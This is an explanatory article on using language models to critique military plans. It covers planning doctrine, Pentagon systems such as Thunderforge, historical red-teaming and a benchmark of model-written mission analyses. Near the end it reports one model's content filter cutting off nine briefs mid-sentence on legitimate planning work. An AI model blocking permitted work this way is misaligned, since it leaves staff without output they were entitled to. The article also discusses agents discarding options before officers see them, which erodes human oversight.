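# AI Critique of Military Plans and the Limits of Trust in Advisory Systems

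## How a military plan is made and where an AI adviser enters

AI critique of military plans is the use of artificial intelligence to find weaknesses in a plan that officers have drafted and to suggest alternatives. The software is usually a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. It is a type of advisory system, which offers analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired a company to build such a system for two of its major headquarters, and by August 2026 it was offering general-purpose models across its workforce. How much planners can rely on the advice depends partly on when in the planning process it arrives and partly on what kind of advice it is.

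### What a plan is and who makes it

An operational plan sets out how a commander will use forces, supplies and time to reach an objective set by political leaders. It sits between strategy and tactics. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the operational level links the actions of units in the field to strategic objectives. A plan at that level might govern the movement of ships, aircraft, troops, fuel and ammunition across a region for weeks. It also includes options for changed circumstances within the operation, which planners call branches ("what if?"), and options for the operation that follows, which they call sequels ("what's next?").

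Officers called planners prepare a plan. Together they form a staff, with sections for intelligence, operations, supply and other specialities. The commander makes the decisions and is accountable for the result. In the United States, the largest plans come from the combatant commands, each of which is responsible for a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command or European Command, or for a function such as transport. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is a primer for officers at these commands and at the joint headquarters just below them, but official doctrine takes precedence over it.

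The doctrine for American planners is JP 5-0, *Joint Planning* ("joint" means involving more than one service), the keystone document in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*. By policy, doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. Nobody is therefore bound by the result of the planning process or by software that contributes to it.

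### The seven steps

The first step is planning initiation, when a higher authority or the commander orders the work to begin. The staff gathers what it already knows and works out how much time it has, and the commander gives some early guidance.

In mission analysis, the staff defines the problem by listing tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, risks and missing information. Assumptions stand in for facts that nobody has yet, so they need some care. NATO requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It forbids planners to assume away a critical problem, for instance by crediting their own side with unrealistic capabilities. If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff needs a branch.

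In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, normally several. Each is a possible way to carry out the mission, described in enough detail to compare with the others.

They then analyse each one, mainly by wargaming it. A wargame is a structured contest in which people or machines play the sides to test a plan or study decisions. In its simplest staff form, one officer announces a move, another answers for the opponent, the first responds, and a third writes down every shortage and decision that comes up. Some headquarters give the opponent's part to a red team, a group whose job is to challenge the plan.

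The staff then compares the surviving courses of action against criteria it fixed beforehand, such as speed, risk to the force or demand on transport. In the sixth step, approval, the commander picks one, alters one, combines two or sends the staff back to work. The last step is to turn the choice into a full plan or order, with annexes on subjects such as supply, communications and medical support.

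In practice, staffs go back and forth between these steps, and they are always short of time. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO's rule of thumb is that each should take no more than a third of the available time to reach the commander's decision, leaving the rest for subordinates. This time pressure explains much of the appeal of fast software. Errors in early steps also carry over into later ones. If staff record the wrong capacity for a harbour during mission analysis, they will base every course of action on that figure and use it again when they test the courses of action in the wargame.

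NATO's process also has seven activities, and most of them match the American ones. The two processes differ most clearly at the start. In NATO, political authorities first task the strategic commander to assess the crisis and develop military options, and operational planning begins only after those authorities have selected one. The operational headquarters can influence the options only once, when it advises the strategic commander. NATO also formally validates courses of action after the wargame, when it compares them, whereas an American staff checks their validity while still drafting them.

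### Five tests and an invented plan

The American validity check consists of five tests. A course of action must be adequate, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete.

Suppose a force has to hold a position for ten days with no stockpile ashore, and all its supplies must come through one port. The force needs 600 tonnes a day, but the port can unload only 500. Over ten days, the force receives 5,000 of the 6,000 tonnes it needs, so it ends 1,000 tonnes short.

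| Test | Question for the staff | The port plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | Yes, if the supplies arrived: holding the position is the task the commander set. |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | No. The port unloads 100 tonnes a day too little. |
| Acceptable | Are the costs and risks in proportion to the gain? | Nobody can tell until the shortage is on the table and the commander knows what the troops would go without. |
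| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other courses of action? | One plan alone cannot pass or fail. A second plan through the same port, with the ships in a different order, would hardly count as an alternative. |
| Complete | Does it cover who, what, where, when, why and how? | Not if it leaves out who runs the port and what happens when a crane breaks. |

The numbers in this example are deliberately easy. A real plan would put them in different places, with the daily requirement in a supply annex, the port's capacity in an engineering survey, and the length of the operation in the commander's guidance. The plan would still fail even though each number could be correct on its own.

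NATO's doctrine uses a similar case to illustrate factor analysis, a method that moves from a fact to its significance and then to an action. The fact is that the available seaports have limited throughput. The significance is that they cannot support the rapid deployment of large, heavy forces. The actions are to send specialist units ahead to expand the ports, agree with the host nation and other users on how the ports will be used, and have alternatives ready. For the invented plan, these actions mean more cranes, a bigger share of the quays, or a second port.

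Using the second port would be a branch of the plan, so planners would have to define in advance what triggers it. Another NATO example, about a supply base under threat of ground attack, shows what they need to write down. They specify the intelligence that would signal trouble (a high threat of an attack that would degrade the base for more than two weeks), the conditions on their own side that must hold before a move (the alternate base is ready, local security forces can protect it, and the commander has authority to shift), and the decision that follows when both are in place. If a critic says only that "the plan depends on one port", planners still have to work out all of these details.

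### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the request and the text it has produced so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats, hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers first adjust these settings until the model predicts its training text well, then adjust them further to make answers that people or automatic checks rate highly more likely. Newer models also write out long intermediate working before the final answer, which helps a great deal with arithmetic and multi-step problems. Given the port plan, a current model will almost certainly get the 1,000 tonnes right. But the basic procedure doesn't include looking anything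 up, so the same steps can also produce a confident description of a quay that doesn't exist.

Builders of planning tools therefore surround the model with other software. The most common addition is retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a store of documents and pastes them into the request. The model can then work from the survey of the port instead of from general training text about ports. The answer can be no better than the survey, and the model will still produce one if the search misses the relevant page. Builders can also link the model to a simulation, a separate program that does the calculation. The model writes the inputs, the simulation counts ships, cranes and tonnes hour by hour, and the model turns the output into prose. Errors can come from the inputs or from the simulation's assumptions, such as whether cranes break down.

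The third addition is the agent, a model that runs in a loop with a goal and a set of tools, so it can take several steps without a new request each time. Several agents can divide the labour. For the port plan, one might check supply figures, another the threat to shipping and a third the law on using a foreign harbour, while a fourth merges their findings. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, describe this ability to work on parts of a complex problem in parallel as one of the main advantages of such systems. They also expect other benefits, including alternatives that an institution would not have produced on its own, but their argument for this is conceptual and they report no trial of it. The gain from dividing labour is more modest and easier to believe. If all four agents run on the same underlying model, however, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement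 is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent advisers.

### The systems in use or on trial

Thunderforge comes closest to a machine critic of plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, announced it on 5 March 2025 with a prototype contract for Scale AI. It combines Scale AI's agents, the defence company Anduril's Lattice software platform and Microsoft's language models, and was to go first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) noted that the contract's value was not public. The unit's stated purpose was to speed up large-scale planning, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). ExecutiveGov listed Thunderforge's first tasks as campaign development, distributing resources across a theatre and strategic analysis. Bryce Goodman,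 who leads the programme for the unit, complained in the same article of planners' "decades-old technology and methodologies".

A later IEEE Spectrum article, quoted at length in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes how Thunderforge critiques plans. Several AI agents analyse a war plan in parallel from the standpoint of different military domains (land, sea, air and so on) and flag weaknesses that human planners may have neglected. This places Thunderforge mainly in the fourth step of the planning process, the analysis of courses of action, and partly in their development. In June 2025, Indo-Pacific Command tried some of its functions in a tabletop exercise, a wargame with no troops in the field. The links to internal databases and military simulations were still only planned, and the article described the whole project as being in its early stages.

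Goodman acknowledged that language models can state falsehoods with full confidence. His example was a plan that seemed convincing but sent a warship straight through Australia. Anyone checking a map would catch that error in seconds, but errors like the port's missing 100 tonnes a day take longer to find because they look like ordinary staff work.

Scale AI's own claims go much further. Dan Tadross, who runs its public-sector business, told IEEE Spectrum that the agents combine separate analyses into a more comprehensive view. He said the operator moves from "in the loop", which ordinarily means approving an output before it takes effect, to "on the loop", which means supervising with the option to step in. In a company paper, Scale AI promises thousands of scenarios in parallel, far faster than an adversary's decision cycle. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*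 sets the Defense Innovation Unit's language of "AI-assisted planning" beside an article that describes a different product, in which Alex Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, imagined "AI agents at the helm" and battle strategies that adapt in real time. The contract, the companies, the two commands and the June exercise are on the public record, but so far only the people building the system have vouched for the quality of its criticism. The detailed descriptions date from 2025, so the version in use in late 2026 may differ.

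Scale AI also sells Donovan, which predates Thunderforge. It lets government staff ask language models questions about their own documents, including on classified networks. It fits most naturally into mission analysis, where officers must quickly read a great deal and extract tasks, limits and gaps. A user can also paste in a draft plan and ask for objections.

Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software to recognise objects in drone footage. It now combines many sources of intelligence on one display. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and according to press reports the system was used in the 2026 war with Iran. It helps planners with mission analysis by showing where forces are, and it also supports target selection.

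GenAI.mil is a general platform that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its personnel access to commercial language models. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the platform added ChatGPT Mil in August 2026 for document-heavy planning and logistics work. An officer may use it to shorten a briefing, draft an annex or critique a colleague's course of action, so a headquarters can begin using an AI planning adviser without having bought one for that purpose.

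The same commentary describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and produces options for commanders within seconds, while people still choose the targets. As described, it would help staff develop courses of action and perhaps constantly revise plans already under way. The launch is recent and the commentators favour smaller, AI-supported staffs, so the speed and the division of labour are best read as the system's intended design until independent results appear.

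### Criticising a plan, writing one and choosing targets

Advocates often present these uses as one capability. The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, a 2024 proposal by two American officers, recommends AI agents for joint planning and lists their benefits together: recommending where forces should be, ranking entries on the target list, predicting shortages of fuel and munitions, keeping track of the enemy's likely moves, synchronising the commander's guidance, and sending out orders. Predicting a fuel shortage is criticism and sending out orders is drafting, while ranking a target list helps to decide what, and sometimes whom, a force attacks.

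The port plan shows how much these kinds of advice differ. "You will be 1,000 tonnes short" is a criticism. The staff can check it in a minute, and if it is wrong they lose only that minute. "Land 100 tonnes a day at the fishing harbour to the north" is part of a new plan. It rests on assumptions about depth, roads and the owner's consent, which the staff must find in a text they did not write. "Destroy the missile battery that covers the fishing harbour" is a target nomination. A mistake in it can kill people, and it raises questions of identification, civilian harm and law that no supply calculation can settle.

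Evidence about one use does not carry over to the others. War on the Rocks describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software wrote courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of theirs were rated viable. A single vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and the trial was a two-week sprint. It tested the software's ability to write plans, while experienced operators had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of its options unworkable. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that also generates courses of action. Neither case provides much evidence about whether a model can find the fault in a plan that officers have already made.

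Criticizing a plan and writing it are also hard to separate in systems with many agents. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) forecast planning agents that will work through the night with intelligence and logistics agents, debate new options, reject some and send the rest to people in the morning. Two of the three work for Scale AI, as they disclose. In such a system, the criticism happens before any officer sees the plan, and the staff may never learn which options the agents rejected or why. An officer who instead asks a model to critique a draft still has the original plan and can reject the model's objections.

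## What makes a critique of a plan useful

An officer who asks a language model for the weaknesses in a draft plan will have a list within a minute or two, but the length of the list is almost no indication of its usefulness. A comment on a plan is useful if it is correct, matters to the outcome, is new to the staff, and arrives in time to act on. The staff can use these four criteria to judge comments, in addition to the five doctrinal tests for judging the plan itself.

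### Passing three tests and failing the fourth

In the invented port plan from earlier, the force needs 600 tonnes a day and the port can unload 500. A critic warns that loaded ships will run aground at low tide, which would stop unloading for half of every day. Nobody on the staff had thought about tides, there are three weeks left, and losing half the unloading time would wreck the plan. But the warning is false because engineers deepened the berths last year, and the staff loses an hour finding that out.

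Another critic notices that the medical annex lists 40 stretchers but the units hold 38. The critic is right, nobody else had spotted the error, and there is plenty of time to fix it, but the operation will go the same way with 38 stretchers as with 40.

Pointing out the 1,000-tonne shortage is valuable if the headquarters had missed it. If the supply officer reported it yesterday and is already asking for a second port, the model has at best confirmed his calculations. An outsider grading the critique therefore can't tell how much of it was new without knowing what the staff had already found.

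Finally, a critique can fail by coming too late. Suppose the port could unload 600 tonnes if the crane crews worked nights, and their contract requires two weeks' notice. Pointing this out during mission analysis would save the plan. Once the ships are a day from harbour, the staff can no longer give enough notice, and the plan will fail. How early a comment must arrive depends on the change it calls for. The staff can change the order of unloading until the ships dock, but they would have to start deepening a second harbour months ahead.

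The tests also conflict with each other. The safest way to be correct is to repeat what every competent planner already knows, and a critic who spends three days checking a point may deliver it after the commander has decided.

### Six kinds of critique

How anyone would establish that a comment is correct depends on what kind of comment it is.

| Kind of critique | Applied to the port plan | What would verify it |
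|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | The supply annex multiplies 500 tonnes by ten days and gets 6,000. | A calculator: the answer is 5,000. |
| Internal contradiction | The supply annex needs 600 tonnes a day through a port that, in the engineering survey, can unload 500. | The two pages side by side. Deciding which figure to change takes a new survey or a recount of the force's needs. |
| Missing consideration | The plan has no arrangement for a walkout by the dock workers. | A search of the plan confirms the gap. People who know the port can judge whether it matters. |
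| Weak assumption | The figure of 500 tonnes depends on every crane working every day. | Maintenance records and past output give a good idea; the ten days themselves settle it. |
| Likely enemy response | The enemy will mine the channel after the first ships dock. | Intelligence can show whether the enemy has the mines and the means to lay them. Only events show whether it uses them. |
| Better alternative | Land 100 tonnes a day at the fishing harbour to the north. | A survey of depth and roads, then a comparison with the original plan on the same criteria. Nobody gets to carry out both. |

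The staff can settle the first two at a desk. A missing consideration is harder to settle because the critic is claiming both that the plan omits something and that the omission matters. Every plan omits thousands of things, such as earthquakes and currency crises, so a critic can be right about an omission without helping anyone.

Predictions about the enemy are also hard to check. A wargame can show that if mines close the channel for two days, the force loses another 1,000 tonnes and its shortage doubles, but it can't show how likely the enemy is to lay them. Acting on the warning can also make it impossible to tell whether it was right. If the staff sends minesweepers and no mines appear, the critic may have been wrong, or the minesweepers may have deterred the enemy from laying them.

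A critic's record on one kind of comment is a poor guide to its record on another. If a model catches every arithmetic error in a plan, for example, that gives the staff no grounds to trust its forecast of what the enemy will do.

### The price of a long list

Suppose a plan has ten serious flaws and the staff has found six of them. Two critics read the plan. Critic A raises 40 points and critic B raises 10, and an officer needs ten minutes to check each point.

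| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Points raised | 40 | 10 |
| Points that are right | 8 | 5 |
| Points that are right and new to the staff | 3 | 1 |
| Time to check the whole list | 400 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Checking time per new flaw | 133 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Flaws the staff knows about afterwards | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A finds three times as many new flaws as B and leaves one undiscovered, compared with three for B. B still looks like the better critic by most ordinary standards, because half of its points are right, compared with a fifth of A's, and each new flaw takes less effort to find.

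The choice depends on V, the value of a new flaw measured in minutes of an officer's time. A's list is worth 3V − 400 and B's is worth V − 100. B's list is worth the effort once V is above 100, and A's is better than B's once V is above 150. A flaw that could strand a force without supplies is worth far more than 150 minutes of one officer's time, so a staff with a free day should prefer A's list.

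A staff with a briefing in two hours should choose critique B over critique A if only one officer is free to check it. A makes 40 points, three of which are new flaws, and B makes 10, one of which is new. At 10 minutes a point, the officer can check all of B in 100 minutes and find its one new flaw. In the same time the officer could check only 10 of A's points and, if they are in no particular order, would find an average of 0.75 new flaws. It would take more than 133 minutes for A's average to exceed one. Four officers could check all 40 of A's points in 100 minutes and find all three new flaws, so a staff with that many readers should choose A.

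Wrong points take time to check, and they can also add errors to the plan. A's list contains 32 wrong points and B's contains five. If a tired officer accepts one wrong point in every sixteen, A's list adds two new errors on average while exposing three old ones. B's list adds about a third of an error. This is a good reason to prefer B when the staff is too junior or too rushed to check properly, whatever V is.

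The ten-minute figure is the least realistic part of the example. An officer can settle a complaint about arithmetic in one minute, but might need a week of intelligence work to check a claim about enemy minelayers. The total of ten flaws is also artificial, because a real headquarters never knows how many flaws remain. Researchers who want to measure a critic therefore have to plant errors in a plan themselves.

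A language model will produce a list like A's if asked for every conceivable weakness, and something closer to B's if asked for the five that matter most. The extra points in the longer list take almost no effort to generate, but people have to do all the work of checking them. Asking for fewer points helps only if the model ranks them well, because a short list is quicker to read but not useful if it leaves out the three new flaws.

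### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A machine critic has to be compared with human critics, who are far from perfect, rather than with an ideal reader. Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person thinks of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested how well this works compared with real disagreement.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other group members, but which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these members shared the participant's preference for a low award, and the third either agreed or argued for a high one. In some groups the dissenter held this view sincerely, and in others the experimenter had asked them to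 play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter gave identical arguments, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from the dissenter's sincerity. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated their own ideas from paraphrases of the arguments.

In earlier work, devil's advocates had mostly led people to think of more support for the views they already held, according to *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). This may have happened only because nobody knew what the advocate really believed. Nemeth and her colleagues therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion was unknown, one who agreed with the assigned position, and one who disagreed with it. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions that people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than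 all three advocates.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She also holds that a single challenger frees other people from the pressure of a unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong. This is a problem for the four tests, which give a false comment no credit. A staff that rechecks the tide tables because of a mistaken warning may notice something else in them.

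Nemeth's experiments involved people deciding a compensation case, which differs from a military staff reviewing a plan it has worked on for weeks. Still, an officer who tells a model to attack the plan has appointed a devil's advocate, and the staff know it. The experiments give some reason to doubt that such a critic would lead the staff to rethink the plan, though the dissenters were presented as people, and readers may treat a machine differently. They give no reason to doubt that the model can find a wrong total in an annex, because that doesn't depend on the critic's sincerity.

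### Official red teams

Armed forces have tried to make criticism routine. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) lists the purposes of red teaming as exposing hidden biases, challenging assumptions, finding flaws in logic, widening the search for information, offering alternatives and stress-testing a plan. It distinguishes a red team from a "red cell", a group that plays the adversary. For the port plan, a red team would ask whether the cranes will work every day, while a red cell would decide where to lay the mines.

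According to the handbook, formal red teams can take a long time to set up, and there are often too few people to form one. This edition therefore concentrates on quick techniques that planners can use on their own work, and keeps the slower ones, which can take several hours, for complex problems. *Forgotten ADF red teaming and alternative analysis*, an Australian article in The Forge, similarly argues that wargames take a lot of time and preparation from key planners, and that simpler methods could help throughout the planning process. Planners who critique their own work save time but lose some of the independence that makes an outside team useful.

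Formal exercises to critique plans are scarce. The Ministry of Defence's challenge office ran almost 40 in two and a half years, along with dozens of informal ones and some rapid ones on subjects such as Ukraine, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming* (2023). That is a little over one formal exercise a month for an entire ministry. For most plans, the realistic alternative to an AI critique is a quick review by a colleague, or no review at all. The figure doesn't show how many flaws the exercises found or how many of the objections were wrong.

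### Midway

Even a good criticism is useful only if someone is willing to accept it. Writers on wargaming often cite the Japanese games of May 1942, held aboard the battleship Yamato a month before the Battle of Midway. In the best-known story, the player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway to attack the Japanese carriers. The dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who ran the game, reduced the nine hits to three, so Akagi survived, and Kaga came back for a later game. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day.

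The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a stronger version of the story, in which the Japanese officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled it impossible. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) is much more skeptical. No records of the game survive, and the museum's curator, Rob Doane, points out that the story of the nine hits rests on one witness, the airman Fuchida Mitsuo, who wrote years later and was wrong about several other things, including whether he attended the Japanese surrender.

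Doane also defends the ruling itself. The bombers in the game flew from land, and when land-based B-17s attacked the real carriers, they hit nothing; dive bombers sank the ships. Ugaki may therefore have been right about the nine hits.

If the story is true, his mistake was to stop there. There were two points to take from the game: that high-level bombers would score nine hits, and that the plan might have to work even after the loss of two carriers. He could have rejected the first and still asked his staff for a branch plan to cover the second. People who reject a critic's reasoning often reject the conclusion too. That mistake will be easy to make with a language model, which can reach a sound conclusion from an invented fact.

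### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge is much better documented, but people still disagree about what happened. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the services, ran the exercise in July and August 2002 with 13,500 personnel and a budget of $250 million. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether a task force could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations", the command's new concept. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing force, Red, against the American force, Blue.

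Red attacked first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in at most ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, ordered the controllers to refloat the ships. He had live troops waiting to practise a landing, and he told reporters at a Pentagon briefing that he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002).

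Kernan also questioned how much the sinking proved. The live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software had moved the simulated fleet to match, so ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon were in plain view. The simulated ships' defences had also kept firing at civilian traffic, so the controllers had switched them off. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) finds this explanation persuasive but concedes that the official report does not give it as the cause.

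Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), deals with a different fault, which was that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles that Red had launched from the air. A retired naval officer recalculated the damage without any hits from Red's air-launched missiles, and only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off the list of losses. This helps Van Riper's case but does not answer the complaint that the fleet was in the wrong place.

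Refloating the ships was reasonable because it gave the plan another test. Blue learned from the attack and, in Zenko's account, fought off the later ones. The interventions that followed are much harder to defend. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to Red directly. Controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them. Later, when Blue found it was too weak to take four defended islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them, which did not test the plan at all. Kernan denied that the command had decided the result beforehand, but its final report, which Zenko quotes, concedes that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) treats the exercise as an example of how not to run a wargame, although Anderson had served on the Red side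 and was hardly neutral.

The attack also shows that it can be hard to say what a staff "already has". Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary of 15 July, twelve days before the attack, in which Blue's analysts noted that Red aircraft were practising over water, apparently so that missiles from the air and the surface would reach a valuable ship at the same time. Yet Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, admitted at the briefing that Blue's staff had no idea what was coming, although its commander had sensed it. A critic who had shown the staff that summary and explained what it meant would have told them something new. Software that searches a headquarters' own documents could plausibly do the same.

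Van Riper rated most of his objections by how much they would distort the assessment, a practice any critic, human or machine, could copy. He called the one-sided simulated news coverage minor and the loss of a thinking enemy very significant, so a reader short on time knew where to begin. Zenko writes that he gave six copies of his critique to the command's leaders and heard nothing back. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) describes an eleven-year wait for a partial public release after a request made in 2013.

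Kernan had picked Van Riper because he was controversial. This gave the event a sincere dissenter of the kind Nemeth recommends, and one who distrusted the command's new concepts from the start and wanted to beat them. Kernan complained that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, when the command meant it as an experiment to test those concepts. The criticism may still have had some effect. By September Kernan was holding back two of the four main concepts, including the intelligence method that had failed to warn the staff, saying the methods and tools were not ready. Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, became an advocate of red teams and by his own estimate set up at least 20 in later commands.

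## Finding what a plan leaves out

A reviewer can check a figure in a plan against its source, but has to think of casualties unprompted to notice that the plan makes no arrangement for them. Such gaps do the most damage in mission analysis because they carry over into every course of action. The most direct evidence on how language models handle this step comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with fixed marking) released in October 2026.

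### Ten invented crises

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models by having them write a mission analysis for each of ten invented crises. The models worked from packets of ten to twelve documents like those a real staff would receive: the order from higher command, intelligence summaries, lists of each side's forces, a country study, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. The places and governments are real, but none of the text was on the internet, so no model could have memorised it. The experts who wrote the packets left some reports unconfirmed and some figures in conflict, because recognising these problems is part of the test.

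The instructions listed twelve subjects to cover, including tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and decision points. They also capped each brief at 3,000 words, about the length of a real staff's brief, and the researchers cut anything beyond that before marking. Each model wrote at least three briefs per crisis.

For each crisis, the experts also wrote a checklist of 74 to 170 yes-or-no items, 1,257 in all. About a third concern facts stated in a single document, about a third require the model to combine several facts, and slightly more than a third are judgements that appear in no document. In the invented port plan, "the port can unload 500 tonnes a day" is a stated fact. The daily shortage of 100 tonnes combines figures from two documents. The commander's need to decide on a second port before the ships sail is an inferred judgement if it appears in no document.

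The checklist has 1,100 items that describe something a good brief should contain and 157 that describe mistakes, such as presenting an intelligence assessment of moderate confidence as established fact. Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded every brief against the checklist.

### How a brief earns its score

The experts fixed the value of each item in advance. A brief earns 9 points for a critically important item, 5 for an important one and 2 for a slightly important one. It loses 5 points for a detrimental move and 9 for a critically detrimental one. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the total available for positive items. A perfect brief scores 1, an empty one scores 0, and one that loses more points than it earns scores below 0.

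Suppose a small checklist has twenty positive items worth 140 points, and a brief satisfies half of them.

| Items on the checklist | Points each | What the brief did | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 critically important | 9 | Satisfied 6 | 54 |
| 10 important | 5 | Satisfied 4 | 20 |
| 1 critically detrimental | −9 | Made the wrong move | −9 |
| Total | | | 65 |

The brief earns 74 points and loses 9 for a wrong move, so it scores 65/140, or 0.46. Without the wrong move, it would have scored 0.53. One more critically important item would have offset the penalty exactly, even though such a mistake could wreck an operation, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also count wrong moves separately.

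### What the models missed

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.57. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 came next, and the weakest of the twenty models got 38 per cent right. With only ten crises, the scores are too uncertain to separate models ranked next to each other, but the gap between top and bottom is reliable.

Together, the sixteen models in the main comparison satisfied 58 per cent of the positive items on stated facts, 49 per cent of those on combined facts and 33 per cent of those on inferred judgements, and each model's scores followed the same order. By topic, the models did best on what the force must and must not do (72 per cent) and worst on what the commander will need to know before each decision (31 per cent). The 31 per cent figure may be a little unfair to the models. The experts based the checklist partly on documents that a completed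 mission analysis would produce, including the commander's information requirements, and withheld those documents from the models. An item taken from those documents could require one particular conclusion where the packet would also support others.

One of the crises, Gulf Guardian, concerns Cuba. Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations force to protect Cuban civilians, but the American president has declared a no-fly zone over the coast. The staff must also plan for regime change, but separately from the protective operation, so as not to support the claim that the operation is a pretext for invasion. One checklist item covers how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's centre of gravity, the main source of its strength. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for the release of evidence about the killings in another, but never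 connected the two. According to the judge, the brief missed that protecting civilians would weaken the regime's ability to rule by force and undercut its attempts to blame others.

The same brief also left out a much easier item, the names of the seven governments that have offered help. It cited the packet's table of those governments three times but referred to them only as "willing regional partners". An officer calling the embassies would need the names. Another of the model's three briefs on the same crisis listed all seven, so the omission was partly luck. A staff that ran the model several times and merged the results might recover some of what a single run drops.

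Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failed positive items by keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60 per cent were outright omissions and under 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements, while 28 per cent fitted no category. They conclude that models rarely get things wrong in ways that the checklist can catch, but a checklist of things that ought to be present will mostly find omissions. The judge also had no access to the packet, so an invented fact would not be penalised unless an item happened to cover it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes this problem in other tests of model judges, where some errors can be detected only by comparing the answer with the source passage.

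The high share of omissions is still believable, since it also appears in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested medical advice from language models and clinical AI tools and found that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Ignorance of the subject probably does not explain the military result, because four commercial models passed the Army War College's oral examination in early 2026 (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026).

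### Effort, length and refusals

More computation did not fix the problem. In five of the models, the researchers varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model produces before it answers. Raising the effort from low to high changed the scores by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them. GPT-6 Astra produced almost 150 times as much reasoning at high effort as at low, but its score rose by less than 0.01.

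Removing the word limit helped more. The average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.51 to 0.70, the highest score. It had exceeded the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs, so some of the points it seemed to miss were in text the researchers had cut. The main results therefore partly measure how well a model chooses what to put in 3,000 words, which is a fair thing to ask of a staff officer too. Even without the limit, the best briefs missed about 30 per cent of the available credit, and longer briefs take more time to read. GPT-6 Astra's average brief grew from 2,300 words to 7,100, while its score rose by 0.08.

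Claude Fable 5.1's content filter, which blocks output that the developer considers dangerous, cut off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence without explanation, including all five on one crisis and four of the five on another. Excluding those nine would raise its score from 0.43 to 0.51. But a headquarters would need a brief on whatever crisis it faced, so it would have to find out before an emergency which subjects trigger the filter.

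No human staff took the test, so it is hard to say how bad a score of 0.57 is. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and the researchers spent their experts' time on the checklists instead. A good staff might score 0.9, or only 0.6. The test also covers only mission analysis in the American tradition.

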